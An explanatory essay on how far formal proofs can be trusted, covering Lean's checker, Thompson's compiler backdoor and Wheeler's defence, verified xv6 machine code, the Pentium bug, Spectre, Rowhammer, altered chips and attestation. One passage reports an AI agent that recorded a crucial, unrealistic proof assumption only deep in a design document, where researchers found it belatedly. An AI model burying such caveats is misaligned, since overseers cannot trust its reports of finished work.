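Hardly anyone who relies on Lean has studied its checker, so their confidence must come from somewhere else. For Thomas Hales, who led the effort to verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, it comes partly from mathematics. In 1901 Russell discovered that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction. The set of all sets that are not elements of themselves would be an element of itself if and only if it were not. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in type theory it is a syntax error even to write down such a set. He also cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that mathematics can be translated from set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and from a version of that type theory back into set theory with some inaccessible cardinals added.

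This is a good reason to trust Lean's logic. It is a weaker reason to trust Lean's checker, because the 2026 bugs were all mistakes in programs, not flaws in the logic. The evidence for the checker is how well it withstands attempts by people and AI systems to break it.

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process. Colleagues read a proof, discuss it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere, and in doing so they find mistakes. Proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody does this with them, so in their view such proofs give little reason for confidence. They also thought that fully formal proofs would remain rare even in mathematics: "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will."

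That prediction now looks doubtful. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work, but in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean's mathematics library contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

The argument about social processes is harder to dismiss. The false Collatz proof lasted only three days, probably because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention. A false proof that a drone's motors never stop in mid-air would attract much less, and might go unnoticed until a drone fell.

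But the social process doesn't have to cover every proof if it covers the checker they all depend on. Everyone who uses Lean benefits when somebody finds a bug in its checker, which helps explain why there are 36 checkers and why OpenAI's staff helped look for faults. Once someone fixes a bug, anyone can rerun old proofs through the corrected version. In ordinary mathematics, nobody rereads hundreds of papers after learning that one of their referees was careless.

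*Accepted proofs* (2023), an essay on how mathematicians come to accept results, warns of growing myths about the correctness of computer proofs. After the events of 2026, one such myth would be that a theorem must be true because some version of Lean accepted it. The Xena Project is equally skeptical of the opposite view, that Lean's bugs make its verdicts nearly worthless.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By the strict standard he recommends to mathematicians, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

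Someone who reads "checked in Lean" in a press release and looks no further can fairly be described as appealing to authority. That description fits less well if she runs the proof through five checkers herself. She still relies on the people who wrote the checkers, but she doesn't need to trust OpenAI, and a rival company could repeat the test and should get the same result. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on calculators from three manufacturers also relies on other people's work, but few would call that an appeal to authority.

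Friedman also cares about understanding, which no number of checkers can provide. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, who asks readers to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points. Anyone who tries soon becomes convinced that two is the maximum. A Lean certificate doesn't provide that experience. The customer waiting for her parcel can do without it, since she needs to know that the motors will keep running and cares much less about why. But an engineer who has to change the drone's software next year will want to understand why it works.

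## What if the compiler or the chip does not behave as the proof assumes?

A proof about a drone's source code protects the drone only if the compiler translates the code faithfully and the chip executes the result correctly. The wrong-code bugs that Csmith found in C compilers were accidents, but Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed that somebody could plant such a fault on purpose and leave no trace of it in any source code.

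### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts with a harmless example. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the source code of the next. Suppose they want to add the notation `\v` for the vertical tab character. The obvious new line defines `\v` as the character `\v`, but the existing compiler rejects it because it doesn't support the notation yet. So they first write the character's number, 11, compile the new compiler and install it. They can then replace the 11 with `\v` in the source code. The number no longer appears there, but every later compiler still translates `\v` correctly because each one gets the number from the machine code of the one before.

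A back door can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the login program and makes the translated program accept a second password, which only he knows.
2. He adds more code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the translation.
3. He compiles all this and installs the result as the official compiler.
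4. He deletes both additions from the source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the back door reappears whenever anyone recompiles either of them. A proof about the login program's source would be valid, but the attacker could still log in as any user. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and his subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. If there were no answer to his argument, proofs could do little to replace trust in people.

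A thorough rewrite of either program might defeat the attack, because the hidden code has to recognise future versions of both.

### Checking one compiler with another

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea to a 1974 report by Paul Karger and Roger Schell and develops a defence. Let S be the compiler's source code, C the suspect machine code, and T a compiler of different origin. In the simplest case, C is supposed to be what the compiler produces when it compiles S.

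1. Compile S with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile S with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with C, bit by bit.

X and C usually contain quite different instructions, because T's programmers made their own choices about which ones to use. But if both compilers translate correctly, X and C are translations of the same source code, so they must produce the same output when they compile S. X produces Y and C produces a copy of itself, so Y and C are identical. If C contains a back door of Thompson's kind and T does not, neither X nor Y contains it, so Y differs from C.

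T can be slow and can even contain a back door of its own, as long as it translates S correctly. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in a matching way, much as a false proof has to get past two proof checkers. The method also requires S to give the same output every time, so a compiler that writes the date into its output needs extra care. Wheeler formally proved that the method works and tried it on four compilers. One was deliberately corrupted, and another was GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, which took many failed attempts.

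A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, S. If S itself contains a back door, someone still has to find it by reading the code or through a proof.

People without a second compiler can start by typing in a program so short that a person can check every byte. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat the process until they have a full compiler. The project Helix demonstrates this by deleting every ready-made tool, rebuilding its compilers from 299 hand-typed bytes, and then running a small language model. However, Helix's checks end at an intermediate language for graphics chips and do not cover the instructions that the chip executes.

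Reproducible builds address a more common danger, tampering at the company that compiles the program. Developers remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as dates and folder names, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can then compile it separately and compare results. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds swapped a source file during the build, so thousands of customers received a back door that the company's stored source code did not contain. An independent build would have differed from the company's. But comparing builds does not reveal a corrupted compiler if everyone uses it, because the resulting files all match.

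### Proofs about the exact bytes

A verified compiler such as CompCert removes most of this uncertainty for anyone who trusts the compiler's own machine code. Engineers can also avoid having to trust the compiler by proving the theorem about its output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) did this in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* for xv6, a small Unix-like operating system from MIT. Their theorem is about the file that the build produces, so GCC is outside the trusted base. If GCC had added something that broke the specification, the proof would have failed.

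The theorem implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds with eight processor cores running at once and if the power fails at any moment. The theorem does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything.

The proof took 102 days with the help of AI agents. It has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 8,725 instructions. That is 183 lines per instruction, more than five times the ratio in Claude's library proofs. Any change to the source code moves instructions and addresses throughout the file and breaks proofs everywhere. Each time, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, which few human engineers would have had the patience to do.

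Rocq's proof checker is itself compiled, so Thompson's argument also applies to it. Wheeler's method helps, as does running several checkers built with different compilers.

### Models of an instruction set

A theorem about machine code needs a description of what each instruction does. Good complained in 1988 that software engineers got this from a reference manual when they needed a mathematical function. Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes*, wrote such a function for RISC-V by translating its English manual. One instruction, JALR, jumps to another place in the program and records where to return. Let x be the number in a register, i an offset that the instruction contains, and p the instruction's own address. The formal rule amounts to this:

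- The target is x + i with its last binary digit set to 0.
- If the target is not a multiple of 4, the processor signals an error.
- Otherwise it stores p + 4 and continues at the target.

If x is 1,000 and i is 9, the sum is 1,009 and the processor continues at 1,008. If i is 7, the target is 1,006, which causes an error because it is not a multiple of 4. The two English paragraphs that Bourgeat and colleagues translated do not specify whether the processor still stores p + 4 when there is an error. A formal rule has to specify this, and in theirs the processor does not store p + 4.

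In *How can you trust formally verified software?*, a talk about his work at the chip designer Arm, Reid (2017) asks whether such descriptions are correct and whether the chips match them. Arm's engineers turned the manual into a specification that a computer could run, ran the company's processor tests on it, and used model checking, a formal verification method, to compare processor designs with it. Reid described the remaining challenge as getting the specification down to zero bugs while the architecture kept changing.

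RISC-V's official formal description, written in a language called Sail, still had a bug in 2026. An operating system keeps tables that determine which memory each program may use, and the processor marks an entry when a program uses that memory. In the description, one core could write a marked entry back after another core had deleted it, which restored a program's access to memory it no longer owned. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug because they couldn't complete a proof, and the description's developers agreed it was a real problem.

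They also tested their system model against two simulators and a real RISC-V board. Each test runs a short program and records its results, and the team then has to prove that the system model allows every recorded result. DO-333 requires a system model to include everything the real machine can do, and these tests check that only for the cases somebody tests. RISC-V chips may reorder memory operations more freely than the xv6 model allows, and the theorem doesn't cover chips that do.

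A wrong assumption about the machine can make a theorem worthless. At one point, the theorem that files survive a power failure assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every failure. An AI agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

In *Machine models under formal methods* (Bennett, 2017), an exchange between safety engineers, Todd Carpenter points out that many processors carry out their instructions with microcode, a layer of programming below the instruction set. He adds that nobody developed this microcode with formal methods and that some chips load it each time they start. Thompson had warned that a well-installed bug in microcode would be almost impossible to detect. Bennett replies to Carpenter that he prefers machines simple enough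 to understand completely.

### A faulty table in the Pentium

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

The Pentium worked out a quotient one digit at a time, as in long division, but in base 4 and with digits from −2 to 2. Let d be the divisor and r the remainder so far. Each step chooses a digit q and replaces r with

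4r − qd.

The method works as long as r stays between −(2/3)d and (2/3)d. If r is at its upper limit, 4r is (8/3)d, and choosing q = 2 brings the remainder back to (2/3)d. To save time, the chip looked up q in a table. Five entries near the upper limit contained 0 instead of 2. A division that used one of them ended the step with a remainder of about (8/3)d, four times the limit, and later digits could not correct the error.

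Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would give a wrong result. Someone who tested a billion random divisions would have had about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A proof must show that r stays within its limits for every table entry, so it would have failed at the five bad ones. The limit on r is an invariant, like the car's stopping distance.

Lüth, Hutter and colleagues (2023) report in *Ecosystem for Trustworthy IT* that the fault cost Intel $475 million. They note that manufacturers can't correct hardware after making it, and that hardware suits automatic proof because it has fewer possible states than software. In 1995, Intel's rival AMD obtained a machine-checked proof of the division method in its next processor. Intel later verified its own arithmetic circuits, and used proofs in place of much of the testing for the part of its Core i7 that executes instructions.

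### A light bulb with a proof from program to processor

Most proofs about software assume that a model of the instruction set is right, and most proofs about processors aim to show that the processor matches such a model. Errors can arise if the two proofs use slightly different models. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) joins both kinds of proof in a single Coq theorem about a controller that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network commands.

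The team first built the controller from ordinary parts, a commercial RISC-V chip running C code that GCC had compiled. According to *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020), they then replaced the hardware and the software separately with verified versions, and confirmed that each worked with the ordinary version of the other. The final theorem combines three proofs:

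- The program and its device drivers produce only acceptable sequences of inputs and outputs.
- The compiler's machine code does only what the program allows.
- The processor's circuits execute the machine code as the RISC-V model prescribes.

The third proof is hard because the processor works on up to four instructions at once. If one instruction calculates a number and the next one uses it, the second must not read the old value while the first is still running. The proof must show that the result is always the same as if the processor had finished each instruction before starting the next.

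The RISC-V model connects the software to the hardware but does not appear in the final theorem. If the model's rule for the JALR instruction differed from the English manual, and both the compiler and the processor followed the faulty rule, the light bulb would still work correctly.

The theorem stops at the description of the processor's circuits. According to the project's code repository, mit-plv's *bedrock2*, other tools translate that description twice and load the result onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures. The theorem doesn't cover those tools, the FPGA, the network card, or the relay that switches the bulb. Like the xv6 theorem, it rules out wrong outputs but doesn't guarantee that the light ever comes on.

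More recent projects apply these methods to more demanding systems. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) applies them to a server that uses encryption. IoT Insider's *lowRISC announces formal verification for CHERIoT-Ibex* reports a framework for proving that an open-source Microsoft processor with built-in memory protection matches a Sail description of correct behavior. *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) presents work in progress on a similar processor and a verified operating system, which together are meant to prevent even malicious programs from doing harm.

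### Secrets that leak through timing

A chip can follow its instruction set perfectly and still reveal secrets. Suppose a program compares an entered password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, so it meets its specification. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but an attacker who can measure how long each rejection takes can find the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts.

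Spectre also relies on timing, but it exploits the traces left in a processor's cache by work the processor has undone. In one version, a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading the item there. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed, then supplies one that points to a secret. The processor reads the secret and uses it to choose another place in memory to read. A copy of that place's contents stays in the cache, so the attacker times reads from all the candidate places, and the fastest read reveals the secret.

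The instruction-set model leaves out the cache and any work that the processor does and then undoes, so a proof based on it can't rule out a leak through them. Good described such a model as an illusion that hides some of what the physical machine does. He warned that engineers must be "absolutely certain" that nobody can observe the hidden part, but Spectre let attackers observe it.

Lüth and colleagues explain why such omissions harm security more than correctness. A limit on what a program outputs can be checked one run at a time, and it carries over from the software to hardware that implements the instructions correctly. Secrecy requires comparing two runs. If only the secrets differ, an outsider must not be able to tell the runs apart. A more detailed description of the system includes more that an outsider can observe, such as time and power consumption, so a proof of secrecy at one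 level of detail doesn't carry over to the next.

A more detailed system model can bring timing into the proof, as researchers have done for small security devices, from the software down to the circuits. For a laptop processor, the model would have to describe caches and prediction mechanisms, whose details manufacturers mostly keep secret. Measurements can reveal leaks but can't rule out others. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem does not cover leaks between programs.

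### Memory errors, radiation and wear

Software proofs also assume that memory returns whatever the program last stored. Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the machine refreshes it about every 64 milliseconds. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells could disturb the rows beside it and change their bits before the next refresh. They caused errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, in some cases with about 139,000 reads. At 50 nanoseconds per read, a program can make more than a million reads between refreshes. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter memory it has no permission to write to, and attackers have used it to take control of a computer.

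A more detailed model could include a limit on how often a program may read a row of memory between refreshes, and engineers could prove that the memory controller enforces it. They would have to measure the limit, which has fallen as memory cells have shrunk.

Cosmic radiation can also flip a bit. Designers of spacecraft often use three copies of a circuit and take the majority result. A proof can show that the output is right whenever at most one copy is wrong. Two copies will rarely fail together if their errors are independent. That was a poor assumption for separately written programs, but it is a better one for particles hitting circuits that are some distance apart. Engineers measure the error rate by putting chips in a particle beam. (Three copies of the Pentium would have agreed on the same wrong quotient.)

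Wear is harder to put into a system model because it differs from chip to chip. Transistors slow down with age and solder joints crack. In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. These cores sometimes calculated wrongly without warning, and some became faulty only after a period of normal service. A theorem about the design cannot detect such faults, but repeated self-tests or comparing the results of two cores can.

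### Altered chips and attestation

Someone could also alter a chip on purpose. Formal verification can look for alterations in the design. In MIT's *CPU Verification Lab* (2026), students use it to look for an arithmetic bug and a backdoor instruction in a flawed practice processor. But formal verification can't find an alteration that the factory adds later. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a chip with a tiny extra circuit that collected a little charge whenever a program performed a certain rare operation. Once the circuit was full, the program gained complete control of the processor. Ordinary tests would almost never perform the operation often enough to trigger the circuit.

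The hardware designer bunnie argues in *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* that publishing a chip's design does not solve this problem, because the buyer can't tell whether the factory followed the design. On his blog, bunniestudios, he complains that manufacturers of security chips offer users no way to inspect them. He proposes photographing chips while they are still on the circuit board, using infra-red light, which passes through silicon. The light's wavelength is many times the size of a modern transistor, so the pictures could reveal a large added block but probably not the Michigan circuit.

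His own password device uses an FPGA instead. An FPGA's manufacturer doesn't know which circuits the buyer will load, so it is harder to plan an alteration that would affect them. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* describes ways to check the loaded circuits but does not cover whether the FPGA itself is genuine.

Even if every chip were genuine, the owner of a drone would still need to know whether it is running the verified program. Remote attestation addresses this question:

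1. The owner's computer sends the drone a random number.
2. A security chip in the drone calculates a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads, and signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key.
3. The owner's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the verified program.

The random number prevents the drone from replaying an old answer. If the check succeeds, the owner knows that a chip with a valid key reported loading exactly the bytes that a theorem about the machine code applies to. Attestation does not show that the program is correct, since a program full of bugs also has a fingerprint. Nor does it show that nothing has altered the program's memory since it loaded, or that the processor and the altitude sensor work. It also depends on the manufacturer keeping the key secret. In 2018 researchers used an attack related to Spectre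 to extract such keys from Intel processors, and anyone with a stolen key could sign a false report.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that formal verification of programs is impossible in principle. He wrote that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and only observation can establish what a physical process will do. Even arithmetic doesn't settle such questions, since two litres of water mixed with two litres of alcohol make slightly less than four litres. Fetzer's article drew angry letters from computer scientists, several of whom thought he had attacked a claim that nobody made.

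The best reply is that a proof gives a conditional prediction. If the machine behaves as the system model describes, it will meet the specification. Good had described this view a few months earlier. He compared the equations for a computer with Ohm's law, which predicts the voltage across a wire from its current and resistance. Nobody can prove that a particular wire obeys Ohm's law, but electrical engineers measure the wire and rely on the calculation. Good said hardware engineers should likewise test and maintain each computer so that it continues to match its equations.

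Fetzer accepted that proofs are possible relative to assumptions about a machine, so much of the dispute was over the word "verification". He was right that no proof makes a physical machine certain to work, but proofs still add something to testing because they change what engineers have to test. With a proof, engineers need evidence that the chip follows its instruction set and that the sensors are accurate enough, rather than evidence about each program in each situation. The evidence about the chip applies to every program that runs on it.
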